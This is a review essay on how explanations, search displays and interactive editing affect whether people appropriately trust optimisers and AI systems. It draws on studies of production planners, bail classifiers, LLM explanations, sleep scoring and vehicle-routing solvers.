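Genetic algorithms perform well on many engineering problems, yet industry makes little use of them. To find out why, Vincalek, Walton and Evans surveyed 23 people, mostly engineers and students, for *It's the Journey Not the Destination* (2020). Of the 18 who answered a question about whether they trust designs produced by optimisation algorithms, 13 expressed some doubt and only 3 trusted the designs outright. Even so, 12 of the 18 who answered another question thought an algorithm could help them with their own work. Vincalek and colleagues concluded that engineers' trust depends more on whether an algorithm explains how it reached a result than on whether it produces good results.

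The answers support this only in part. Some respondents wanted to check the designs by hand, and one design engineer wanted a real-world test. Either check could show that a design is good without showing how the algorithm found it. Vincalek and colleagues also attribute the doubts to the algorithms being unproven in the respondents' own experience, and the obvious remedy is a record of good results. The survey was small, and at least five respondents knew one of the researchers.

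Vincalek and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 165 architects, 93 per cent of whom wanted to understand the underlying principles of the algorithms they use. This is different from wanting to retrace an algorithm, since a user can understand its principles without being able to retrace any particular run.

Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, asked eleven production planners about programs that repair the production schedule after a late delivery or plan the order of jobs for the coming days. The eleven were the whole planning team for a multinational manufacturer's German plants. Without further information, six would not trust a repaired schedule and eight would not trust a full plan. In earlier conversations, planners had told the researchers that they would recheck every unexplained solution or ignore it.

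They asked for fairly little information. For repairs, all eleven agreed that a description of the schedule, good ratings on the goals that matter, and the reasons for those ratings would be enough. Nine wanted everything about the search to fit into a tooltip, the small box that appears when a user points at something on the screen. Eight wanted to know why a plan that breaks a constraint might still be the right choice.

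These requests make sense because the company's databases are incomplete, so a schedule that is optimal according to the data can still be wrong for the factory. Heider and colleagues report that an exact solver can find the true optimum for the repair task in acceptable time. Using one would remove any doubt about whether the result depended on chance, but a planner would still need to know which assumptions about parts and staff went into the schedule.

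The planners did, however, want to know about the search. Nine had a high or very high interest in learning why the program had stopped finding better plans, and eight wanted a detailed description of the algorithms. None of the eleven said they would trust a program to repair schedules based on its good record alone. Three also wanted descriptions of the solutions, seven wanted both those descriptions and explanations of the process, and one rejected the idea. For full plans, all eleven said they would trust a program with a good record if it described its solutions and how it found them.

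This is good evidence of what one team would ask for before using such a program, but weaker evidence of what the planners would do after a year of good schedules, with a deadline in ten minutes. What people say about trust can differ considerably from what they do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Gaube and colleagues on clinicians who reported scepticism about AI advice but relied on it in practice.

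### How closely trust follows explainability

The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies into one estimate. It found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and users' trust in it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. It used a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ from study to study.

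The squared correlation between explainability and trust is about 0.04, which means that about 4 per cent of the variation in trust goes with variation in explainability. If both follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of the people whose system is more explainable than average would trust it more than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

The results also vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest is sampling error. Their figures imply that the true correlation in most comparable studies is between zero and 0.4. Explainability and trust may therefore be uncorrelated in some settings and about twice as strongly correlated as the average in others.

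Atf and Lewis's selection of studies also has limits. They searched three databases for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 with both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords. This would miss psychology papers and papers that used "transparency" instead of "explainability". They kept 90 of 1,305 search results and excluded studies that did not report the necessary statistics. They write that they excluded qualitative studies, but they count 30 of the 90 as having measured trust with interviews, observations and similar methods, so it is not entirely clear what went into the average.

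Even a precise correlation would not show that explanations cause trust, because people who like a system for other reasons may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly.

More importantly for the dispatcher, a correlation between explainability and trust does not show whether the trust is deserved. Suppose she rates her trust in a good solver and a poor one at 6 out of 10 each. Both vendors then add explanations, and her trust in each rises to 8. A study of her ratings would find that explanations increase trust, even though she still trusts both solvers equally, so the resolution of her trust, in Lee and See's sense, is as poor as before. If her trust had instead risen to 8 for the good solver and fallen to 3 for the poor one, the explanations would have improved her calibration, but her average trust would have dropped.

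### Following a system that one cannot inspect

A field experiment at a large fashion company provides some of the best evidence against the common claim that people trust a system less when they cannot inspect it (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). Employees who decide how many items to send to each shop received recommendations from two models that performed about equally well, only one of which they could interpret. When a decision seemed highly uncertain, they accepted more of the uninterpretable model's recommendations, and their decisions turned out better.

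Interviews suggested two reasons. Employees who thought they understood the interpretable model felt able to correct it, and often did so with too much confidence. They did not feel able to correct the other model, and knowing that colleagues had worked with its developers gave them a reason to trust it.

The same could happen with the readable routing rule from the program search. A dispatcher may decide that its factor of 0.4 is too low and override the rule, though she has no evidence for a better number. With a neural network, she would have no readable factor to dispute.

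The employees could base their trust on their colleagues' involvement, so the experiment does not show that opacity itself creates trust. It also does not show that following an opaque model is wise in general. Following this model improved decisions because the model was good, and the same willingness to follow a bad model would have made them worse.

People may reject a good algorithm for reasons other than opacity. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people could base their forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters. Seeing the model's errors put them off, and they seemed to forgive errors more readily in a person.

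Later experiments gave more mixed results. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier result, because many of the participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Together, the two results suggest that a dispatcher may start with considerable trust in a solver she cannot inspect and lose it at the first plan that looks like a mistake. A plausible explanation for that plan could preserve her trust, whether or not the solver deserves it.

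### Explanations that made people trust a bad model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how easily explanations can produce undeserved trust. Their participants were law students who were all at least somewhat familiar with how judges decide whether to release a defendant on bail. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked them which facts a program should and should not use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the program to use past jail time and past failures to appear in court.

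The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and leaving out the two facts the students wanted. The experiment treated it as a black box, but it was a short list of if-then rules, so the researchers could also show it to people directly. They wrote three explanations of it, each a simpler-looking list of rules that gave the same prediction as the classifier in 97 to 99 per cent of test cases.

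Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
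| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

With about ten students per group, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between 9 and 88 per cent is too large to put down to chance. The students' reasons fit the pattern, since they mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. A warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect.

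The misleading explanations were accurate in the usual technical sense. They could leave out race because other facts about a defendant that are correlated with it can stand in for it. In the electricians' records, where every home with old wiring is large, the explanation "large homes take longer" would match every prediction of a model that uses only the wiring, so a user who checked it against past jobs would find no error.

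The results of this experiment contradict the common claim. Nearly all the students who could inspect the model rejected it, while most of those who saw only a misleading account of it were willing to deploy it. Atf and Lewis quote a later paper by Rudin and colleagues, which similarly argues that interpretable models can also create distrust because they let users work out whether trust is deserved. A vendor who wants more customers and a court that wants a fair program may therefore need different explanations.

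Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore explanations of the classifier, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the classifier. The group was too small to establish much, and exploring helps only if people think to ask the right question, but the result suggests that users who choose the questions are harder to mislead.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

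The classifier in that experiment was untrustworthy as a whole. A language model is usually right about some things and wrong about others, so its users need to tell which answers are right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help users do this when they cannot easily check the answers themselves.

In one experiment, high school graduates judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of them judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw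 either the model's written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation that argued for the answer, or an explanation that argued both for and against it.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
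| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

The last column measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer or chose by coin toss would score zero.

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. But people who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no explanation, and they accepted many more of the right ones. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large with full reasoning as with the two-sided explanation.

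The researchers also calculated "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 per cent, in the group that saw no explanation, so by this measure every kind of explanation in the experiment was somewhat better than none. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that participants in that group lacked the knowledge to judge an answer without an explanation.

Each group made only about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so gaps of 4 or 7 points could easily be due to chance, and even the gap between the best and worst scores in the last column might be. The table does show that the task was hard, since even the most successful groups judged only about 60 per cent of the answers correctly, when guessing would have given 50.

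The two-sided explanation has an advantage for someone who cares more about avoiding wrong answers than accepting right ones. With it, people accepted wrong answers least often, and they still accepted right answers more often than they did without an explanation. For the dispatcher, the equivalent would be a message that putting F on the southern route leaves time for customer C, which is a reason to accept the plan, but makes the southern electrician's day an hour longer, which is a reason to check it again.

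Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83 per cent of cases and the full reasoning in only 56.5 per cent, even though a different model had written the one-sided argument after the answer was produced. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. Feeling that one understands an answer therefore seems a poor guide to whether it is right, which is a problem for studies that measure the quality of explanations by asking users whether they liked them.

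Palod and colleagues set the share of wrong answers at half so that errors would be common enough to study. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such problems than DeepSeek R1, which dates from January 2025. Users who accept every answer will therefore be right more often, but this does not make them better at spotting the remaining errors.

### When experts cannot agree on the right answer

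Kraft and colleagues studied eight professional sleep scorers, all with at least four years of experience, doing their normal work. Sleep scorers go through overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals and mark each arousal, a brief disruption of sleep that helps doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. The work is slow, and experts often disagree. The scorers in the study used an AI system that suggested where the arousals were. Sometimes they saw only its suggestions, and sometimes they also saw its confidence level and which signals had contributed most to each suggestion.

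The scorers rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 out of 10 without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for confidence in their own manual scoring. All eight said the explanations helped them validate the AI's suggestions.

Whether the scorers were right to trust the AI more depends on which standard defines an arousal. Kraft and colleagues used two. The first was a consensus of the scorers' own unaided marks and those of the hospital expert who had originally scored the recordings. The second was the hospital expert's marks alone, which came from the same collection that the AI was trained to reproduce. In one part of the study, the scorers marked a recording on their own, then revised their marks after seeing the AI's.

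| Average scorer | Alone | After seeing the AI's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus arousals found, out of 76 | 53 | 64 |
| Marks that the consensus does not support | 61 | 90 |
| Hospital arousals found, out of 160 | 58 | 88 |
| Marks that the hospital's scoring does not support | 50 | 66 |

With the AI, the scorers found 11 more arousals and added 29 false ones by the consensus standard, so on balance it did not help. By the hospital's standard, they found 30 more and added 16 false ones, which is a clear improvement. These figures combine the sessions with and without explanations. The scorers added more marks when they had explanations, and they rarely deleted any in either case.

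Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations improved the revised marks by about 30 per cent, judged by the hospital's standard and relative to the AI's own performance on the same recording. However, the scorers worked on one patient's recording with explanations and a different patient's without them, so some of the improvement may come from the recordings. The raw scores differed much less, at 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the scorers had the AI's help from the start, the raw score was slightly lower with explanations than without.

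One scorer's behaviour shows that people may rely too much on an AI even when they cannot inspect its reasoning. In the last session, this scorer received suggestions without explanations, looked only at the places the AI had marked, accepted nearly all its suggestions, and finished in 5 minutes, compared with a median of 18 for the group. The scorer's arousal count was the most accurate in that condition because the AI happened to do well on that recording. On other recordings, the same scorer marked far too many arousals and often did worse than the AI alone. The scorer had no way of knowing for which patient following the AI blindly would work.

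Sessions with explanations also lasted about twice as long as sessions without them, partly because the researchers told participants to engage with the explanations. If a company added explanations to its routing software, its dispatcher would also need extra time every morning, which is worth spending only if it leads the dispatcher to catch errors.

### When an explanation contains part of the answer

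The strongest results in favour of explanations come from *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), which tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation on 213 people, using a simulated machine for cooking eggs. Bayesian optimisation is a method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or money, such as setting up a machine. It builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the result, uses the model to choose promising settings to try next, and updates the model after each trial.

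The machine had six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. An optimiser recommended a value for each, but the recommendations were slightly off, and participants had to adjust them to get a perfect soft-boiled egg. They had five attempts per egg and learned after each attempt whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect. Everyone cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them. The explanations were a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, depending on the group.

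| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs, out of 639 | 185 (29%) | 344 (54%) |
| "I was able to understand the AI recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| "I was able to understand how the egg cooking machine works" (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
| Total score on a trust questionnaire | 58.6 | 61.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The format of the explanation had no detectable effect. Participants also found the task less mentally demanding with explanations, although they had more to read.

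Everyone received the explanations second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Chakraborty and colleagues tried to limit this by giving each participant a different kind of egg every time, with different correct settings. But after three eggs and up to fifteen attempts, people would still have had a better feel for the controls and for what "slightly overcooked" implied.

A larger difficulty is that an explanation could give away most of the answer. For the ostrich egg, the text told participants to leave some settings alone and to set the yolk-to-white ratio between 0.6 and 0.7, the egg's temperature between 32 and 34 degrees, and the yolk's between 61 and 62. The correct values were 0.7, 34 and 62. The machine allowed ratios from 0.4 to 1 and egg temperatures from 0 to 35, so the text had narrowed the choices considerably. It resembled a hint more than an account of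 how the optimiser had reached its recommendation, and a hint alone would improve participants' results.

The result is still worth considering. Users of an optimiser often want this kind of information, and the planners in Heider and colleagues' study might well have asked for it. A dispatcher would benefit in the same way from being told that most good plans keep F and G on one route, or that only customer E's place is worth reconsidering. She could act on this and measure the new distance at once. But an experiment of this kind tests whether the extra information is useful, not whether people need to understand an optimiser before they can trust it.

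When the optimiser explained its recommendations, the share of perfect eggs nearly doubled, but the total trust score rose by only about 4 per cent. Some increase was reasonable, because the explanations made the optimiser more useful. The average score for how understandable and predictable the system is stayed at 3.3 out of 5, even though participants agreed more strongly that they understood the recommendations. They seem to have found the system more helpful without finding it much more predictable.

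Everyone in this experiment used the same useful optimiser. Their increased trust was appropriate, but it might have increased just as much if the optimiser's suggested ranges had been wrong. To find out, researchers have to vary the quality of the solutions as well as what users can see or do with them. Liu and colleagues studied this question in their routing experiments.

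## Exploring an optimiser's solution by changing it

Liu and colleagues ran two routing experiments. One tested whether people judge a solver more accurately after watching it improve its plan, and the other tested whether they do so when they can change the plan themselves. Both experiments included solvers of different quality, so the results show whether people trust the better one more.

### Watching the solver improve its plan

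The display experiment had 28 participants, half of whom knew something about optimisation or vehicle routing. Everyone evaluated a good solver and a poor one, each with and without a display of the search. For each combination, they rated plans for four sets of customers and then answered seven questions about the solver, including how much they trusted it overall.

Liu and colleagues prepared both solvers' answers before the experiment, using one real solver. They ran it for up to 30 minutes per problem and used its best plan as the good solver's answer. Then they ran it again with an extra constraint that made the plan 30 per cent longer, and used the result as the poor solver's answer. This gave them full control over the quality of each plan.

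The display replayed the search as an animation. Each time the solver had found a plan shorter than its previous best, the new plan appeared on the map and the line on a chart of total distance dropped.

The number of participants who trusted the poor solver more than the good one rose from 5 of 28 without the display to 13 with it. Six of those 13 were among the more knowledgeable half. Trust in the good solver was already high, and the display had no significant effect on it.

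The chart included a plan only if it beat all the earlier ones, so its line could only fall. A program that draws plans at random and keeps the shortest would produce a falling line too. One participant nevertheless said that the line "convinces me that the solver is doing its work properly".

Liu and colleagues also rescaled the charts to make the lines similarly steep, because people in a pilot had been quick to judge solvers by the slope. This left almost nothing in the display that could distinguish the two solvers. The experiment is good evidence that an uninformative display can create trust, but a better display, such as a chart that included a distance no plan can beat, might have helped people judge the solvers.

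Watching the search also seems to have affected trust in a way that had little to do with the plans. With the display, only 6 people rated the poor solver's plans at least as highly as the good solver's, so at least 7 of the 13 who trusted the poor solver more rated its plans lower. Participants also felt they understood both solvers better with the display. Lee and See had recommended showing users intermediate results in a form they can understand, and this experiment is a reason to be careful with that advice.

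### Changing the plan by hand

The interaction experiment had 30 participants in three groups of ten. It added a medium solver, whose plans were 15 per cent longer than the good solver's. Everyone evaluated six plans from each solver and had up to five minutes per plan.

One group could only look at the plans. A second group could drag a customer to a different place in a route or to a different electrician and immediately see the new total distance. A bar chart recorded every plan they tried, with infeasible ones in red, and they could click a bar to return to that plan.

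The third group could do all this and also had a "re-optimise" button for each electrician, which tried every order of that electrician's customers and chose the shortest feasible one. The button was grey if the order was already the best. This is a limited form of *interactive re-optimisation*, in which the user changes part of a solution and the solver improves the rest without undoing the change. In a fuller version, the dispatcher could fix customer F on the northern route and have the solver replan everyone else's day.

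In the group that could only look, 5 of the 10 participants trusted the medium solver more than the good one, and 2 trusted the poor solver more than the good one. Nobody in the group with the button did either. The group with the button trusted the good solver more, and the medium solver less, than the group that could only look. Trust in the poor solver was low in every group.

The evidence for dragging without the button is weaker. Unlike people who could only look, people in this group trusted the good solver significantly more than the medium one. But their trust in any one solver did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

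Participants' success at finding shorter routes varied with the quality of the solver.

| Solver | Plans improved by dragging only | Plans improved with the button available |
|---|---|---|
| Good | None | One, by one participant |
| Medium (15% longer) | 2.4 of 6 on average | 3 of 6 |
| Poor (30% longer) | 3.6 of 6 on average | 5 of 6 |

For the medium and poor solvers' plans, fewer than half of the improvements in the last column came from the button, and the rest came from dragging. When participants who had the button improved one of the poor solver's plans, they shortened it by 10.5 per cent on average, which still left it about 16 per cent longer than the good solver's plan. Participants could therefore discover that a plan was bad without finding a good one.

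### Why a failed attempt is evidence

Liu and colleagues suggest that people start by trusting all the solvers equally, gain trust when they cannot improve a plan, and lose it when they can. Participants described their reasoning similarly. Of the 20 who could change the plans, 17 thought doing so could increase their trust in a good solver.

The success rates let us estimate how strong this evidence is. With the button, ten people each tried to improve six plans from the good solver, and one of the 60 attempts succeeded. About half of the attempts on the medium solver's plans succeeded. Suppose a dispatcher thinks her solver is equally likely to match the good solver or the medium one. The probability that she fails to improve a plan is 59/60 with the good solver and about 1/2 with the medium one. By Bayes' rule, one failure raises the odds that she has the good solver from 1:1 to about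 2:1, and failures on six different days raise them to about 58:1.

A success is much stronger evidence. It is 30 times as likely with the medium solver as with the good one, so a single improvement changes the odds from 1:1 to 30:1 against the good solver.

People who could only drag customers improved 40 per cent of the medium solver's plans. At that rate, six failures would raise the odds to only about 21:1. Failure is stronger evidence with the button because the search for a shorter route is more thorough. All these figures assume that the dispatcher tries as hard as the participants did and that her attempts on different days are independent. Her failure is hardly evidence if she moves one customer and gives up.

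This test is weaker than asking a program whether any plan with a given change could be at least as short, because that program can prove that none exists by finding a constraint conflict. But the weaker test needs only software that can measure a plan, and the dispatcher can start with whatever looks wrong to her.

### What small changes cannot reveal

The test works only if a bad plan is easier to improve than a good one. This was true in the experiment, perhaps partly because of how Liu and colleagues produced the bad plans. The extra constraint stopped the solver from returning anything shorter, even if a shorter plan was only one move away.

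Real solvers often stop at a plan that no small change can improve, even though better plans exist. With fifteen customers and four electricians, there are about 250 ways to move one customer elsewhere in the plan. A hill climber that tests these moves stops only when none of them shortens the plan. A dispatcher who tries them again will therefore find no improvement, whether the plan is 1 per cent longer than the optimum or 30 per cent. Since she would fail in either case, her failure should not change her trust.

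To learn something, she has to try changes that the solver did not. She might swap two whole neighbourhoods between electricians, which could move six customers at once, or run the solver again from a different starting plan. The re-optimise button also helps, because it considers every order within a route, not just those one move away. But even if all four buttons are grey, a plan that divides the customers differently may be better.

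The experiment has other limits. The difference between 5 people out of 10 and none comes from small groups. If the button had made no difference, all five would still have ended up in the same group about 3 per cent of the time. Most participants were in their twenties, and many were students or researchers. The participants also had nothing to lose by trusting a bad solver, as Liu and colleagues point out, so they were not vulnerable in the way Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

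The simulated solvers were consistently good or bad across problems, whereas a stochastic optimiser may occasionally produce a bad plan. Exploring each day's plan could help the dispatcher notice when this happens. But exploration takes time, and the less knowledgeable participants spent significantly longer on the plans when they could change them.

Liu and colleagues expect the method to work best when users know the problem well and the objective is clear. If the dispatcher wants both short routes and a fair division of work, moving F to another electrician may add 4 kilometres but divide the work more fairly. She then cannot tell whether the change improves the plan, so she cannot treat the result as evidence for or against the solver.

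### Planning radiation treatment

Medical plans often have several objectives. In an earlier project, *Understanding the Relationship between Interactive Optimisation and Visual Analytics*, Liu, Dwyer and colleagues studied planning for prostate brachytherapy, in which surgeons implant radioactive seeds to kill tumour cells. The seeds must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the urethra and rectum.

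In the second of two interview rounds, seven professionals and a pilot participant from the research team tried planning a new form of the treatment, which concentrates on the tumours instead of covering the whole gland evenly. Most made one plan by hand, judged two plans that a solver had produced without human help, and used an interactive tool to improve one of those two. The tool let them move seeds themselves, or lock some in place and have the solver rearrange the others.

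By the end, four of the eight trusted manual planning most and the other four interactive optimisation, while all eight trusted fully automatic optimisation least. One said, "I don't trust any black-box." But they ranked the better of the two automatic plans about as highly as the manual and interactive ones, so they distrusted the method more than their ranking of that plan would suggest.

Using the tool does not seem to have increased trust in interactive optimisation. The four participants who trusted it most at the end had done so from the start, and the three who had trusted no method at first all ended up trusting manual planning. However, three of the five who initially preferred the standard whole-gland treatment had changed their minds by the end. The interactive tool may have caused this, but it also included a map of where tumour cells were likely to be, which one participant gave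 as a reason.

Unlike the routing experiments, this study used expert users, but it did not compare their trust with an independent measure of each method's quality, so it cannot show whether that trust became better calibrated. The experts also never used the option to lock some seeds and re-optimise the rest, although most said it would be useful.

### A grid of different good plans

A solver can also give the user many plans to compare. *MAP-Elites*, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, keeps the best solution it finds of each kind. The user chooses the characteristics that define a kind, and the program divides the range of each one into steps, forming a grid of cells.

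For the electricians, the characteristics might be the largest number of jobs that anyone has and the time when the last electrician gets back. The objective is still the total distance. After a run, the grid might contain these distances:

| Most jobs for one electrician | Last return 15:00–16:00 | Last return 16:00–17:00 | Last return 17:00–18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Empty | 226 km | 221 km |
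| 5 | 234 km | 217 km | 212 km |
| 6 | 238 km | 219 km | 214 km |

The program starts with some random plans and puts each one in its cell. Then it repeatedly takes plans from the grid, recombines or mutates them, and works out which cell each new plan belongs to. If that cell is empty, the new plan goes in; otherwise, the program keeps the shorter of the two plans.

Suppose the next plan is 215 kilometres long, gives nobody more than five jobs, and ends at 16:40. It replaces the 217-kilometre plan in the middle of the table, even though the grid already contains a plan of 212 kilometres. The new plan does not compete with the 212-kilometre plan because they are in different cells.

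The dispatcher can see from this grid that the fairest division of work adds 9 kilometres. But each number is only the shortest distance the search found, and an empty cell may mean that no such plan exists or that the search missed one.

Guckert, Gumpfer and colleagues (2021) apply MAP-Elites to parcel deliveries in *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems*. Vans take parcels to small depots near a city centre, and couriers take them from there on foot, on bicycles or in electric vehicles. The program minimises cost and sorts plans by emissions, distance, number of couriers and delivery time. With 20 steps for each characteristic, the grid has 20⁴ = 160,000 cells, too many for anyone to look through. A companion tool therefore draws each plan as a line across four vertical axes and lets planners highlight only the plans within the ranges they choose.

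The program also records the history of each cell. In one cell, twelve replacements cut the cost from 977 to 874, and the first five achieved about 93 per cent of the reduction. A planner can see that the later replacements mattered little to the cost. But successive plans in a cell can come from different parts of the grid, so the history does not explain why the final plan looks as it does.

Guckert and colleagues expect planners to trust a plan more if they chose it themselves from several alternatives. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If it is true, one danger is that choosing from a grid of mediocre plans might increase trust just as much.

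### Choosing between conflicting objectives

A grid can contain plans that there is no reason to choose. In the table, the 214-kilometre plan with six jobs for one electrician is worse than the 212-kilometre plan on distance and fairness, and no better on finishing time. A solution is *Pareto-optimal* if no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Interactive multi-objective methods help a user choose among Pareto-optimal solutions.

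Companies often combine the objectives into a weighted sum instead, but this can rule out good compromises. Suppose the dispatcher wants to minimise both the total distance and the longest working day, and has three Pareto-optimal plans:

| Plan | Total distance | Longest day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 212 km | 9.5 hours |
| B | 226 km | 8.5 hours |
| C | 237 km | 7.5 hours |

Plan B beats A only if an hour off the longest day is worth more than 14 kilometres, and beats C only if it is worth less than 11. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum will never select B, even though B may be the compromise she wants.

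With a *reference point*, she instead names the values she would like, such as 220 kilometres and 8 hours. The solver calculates how far each plan misses each value, as a fraction of the range among the Pareto-optimal plans, here 25 kilometres and 2 hours. It picks the plan whose worst miss is smallest. Plan A's worst miss is 1.5/2 = 0.75, B's is 0.5/2 = 0.25 and C's is 17/25 = 0.68, so the solver picks B. She can then change her reference point to see what else is possible.

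Reference points belong to a family of interactive methods that *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) traces back to the early 1970s. In STEM (1971), users look at a compromise and say which objectives they are willing to relax. In NIMBUS, they sort the objectives into those that should improve, those that should stay the same and those that may get worse.

Users may not know which objective to compromise on to improve another. *Towards explainable interactive multiobjective optimization* (Misitano, Afsar and colleagues, 2022) presents R-XIMO, a method for advising them. R-XIMO treats the step from reference point to solution as a black box and computes SHAP values for it. With k objectives, there are k × k values φᵢⱼ, each estimating how the desired value for objective j affected objective i in the solution. If all objectives are to be minimised, a positive φᵢⱼ means that the desired value for j made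 i worse.

The user picks a target objective to improve. R-XIMO then looks for the other objective whose desired value worsened the target most, and suggests relaxing that value. If the dispatcher wanted to shorten the longest day, R-XIMO might suggest accepting more driving. She could have guessed this with two objectives, but perhaps not with five.

Misitano and colleagues tried R-XIMO with one expert in Finnish forest management, who had to balance timber income, stored carbon and wildlife habitat. He solved the problem twice, reached a solution he liked after three reference points the first time and two the second, and thought he had needed fewer attempts than usual. He liked the suggestions but ignored the explanations because they were too long. He also said that he did not always understand why R-XIMO had picked one objective over another, which the explanations were meant to tell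 him. The trial suggests that the advice was useful to him, but the evidence is weak because there was only one user and no comparison.

Ceyhan's ParetoChat lets users state their wishes in ordinary language. The dispatcher could type "shorter days, but not much more driving", and a language model would turn this into numbers for the solver. Ceyhan tested the system with another language model acting as the user and a hidden formula for what that user valued. Compared with older interactive methods, ParetoChat needed fewer solutions, but their quality was less consistent.

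Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past courier assignments at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where it sometimes misinterpreted a request. These errors create a new source of opacity, because the dispatcher may receive an excellent answer to a question she did not ask. ParetoChat therefore explains how it translated each request, and Ceyhan recommends showing users the numbers so they can correct them.

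### Later studies of working with optimisers

The manuscript of the routing experiments is dated 2018, and Liu and colleagues published them in a journal in 2022. Several later studies look at people working with optimisers, but most do not measure whether trust matches quality.

*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) had 28 Terranova employees correct faulty schedules, half of them by hand and half with a tool that explains and suggests changes. It measured their speed and accuracy. Both matter to an employer, but people can correct schedules faster and still trust the scheduling program too much.

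*Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) studies how designers experience an optimiser they can talk to, and cites earlier evidence that checking outputs and trying changes helps people calibrate their trust. For *It Was a Magical Box* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 developers of optimisation models. They concluded that dialogue between developers and the people affected helps build trust, and they recommended tools that make trade-offs visible. These conclusions rest on the views of developers, who may know little about how a dispatcher behaves once she has the software.

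*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) more closely resembles the routing experiments. Participants rated their trust in a plan from a language model, then received either an explanation or a chance to choose where the model should start revising the plan. A useful next study would combine before-and-after ratings with solvers of known quality and real money at stake. Researchers could then measure how much each person's trust changed and whether it changed in the right direction.

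### Steering the solver towards one's own prejudices

Exploration can also make users too confident in what they already believe. Guckert and colleagues describe a planner who thinks that a van should always deliver when it passes a customer. If the solver finds a better plan in which the van drives past and comes back later, the planner will probably reject it.

Guckert and colleagues suggest that planners write down their expectations as patterns, for example "a bicycle courier serves customer 2". A program could calculate what share of the patterns each plan contains. They warn against adding this score to the objective, because the search might then settle on plans that match the planner's prejudices instead of the best ones. They also propose highlighting good plans that break the patterns. The planner might then discover that a courier on foot could serve customer 2 without raising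 emissions.

People can't always tell whether an expectation is a prejudice. The brachytherapy planners wanted the seeds to be symmetrical, and the researchers changed the solver to produce more symmetrical plans. Some of the planners' reasons were aesthetic, but they also thought surgeons would find symmetrical plans easier to remember and so make fewer mistakes, a real advantage that the objective had left out.

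The dispatcher can test her preference by calculating how much distance it adds. If she drags F to the northern route and the total rises from 212 to 215 kilometres, she can decide whether her reason for the change justifies the extra 3 kilometres. If she cannot think of a reason, she should probably leave F in the south.

This safeguard is weaker when testing an alternative is expensive. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) describes an optimiser that proposes settings for fusion experiments and uses SHAP and LIME to explain why each proposal looks promising. Experts can discard a proposal if the explanation conflicts with what they know. This could save a costly experiment on a bad proposal, but if the experts discard a good one, they may never find out, because nobody tests it.

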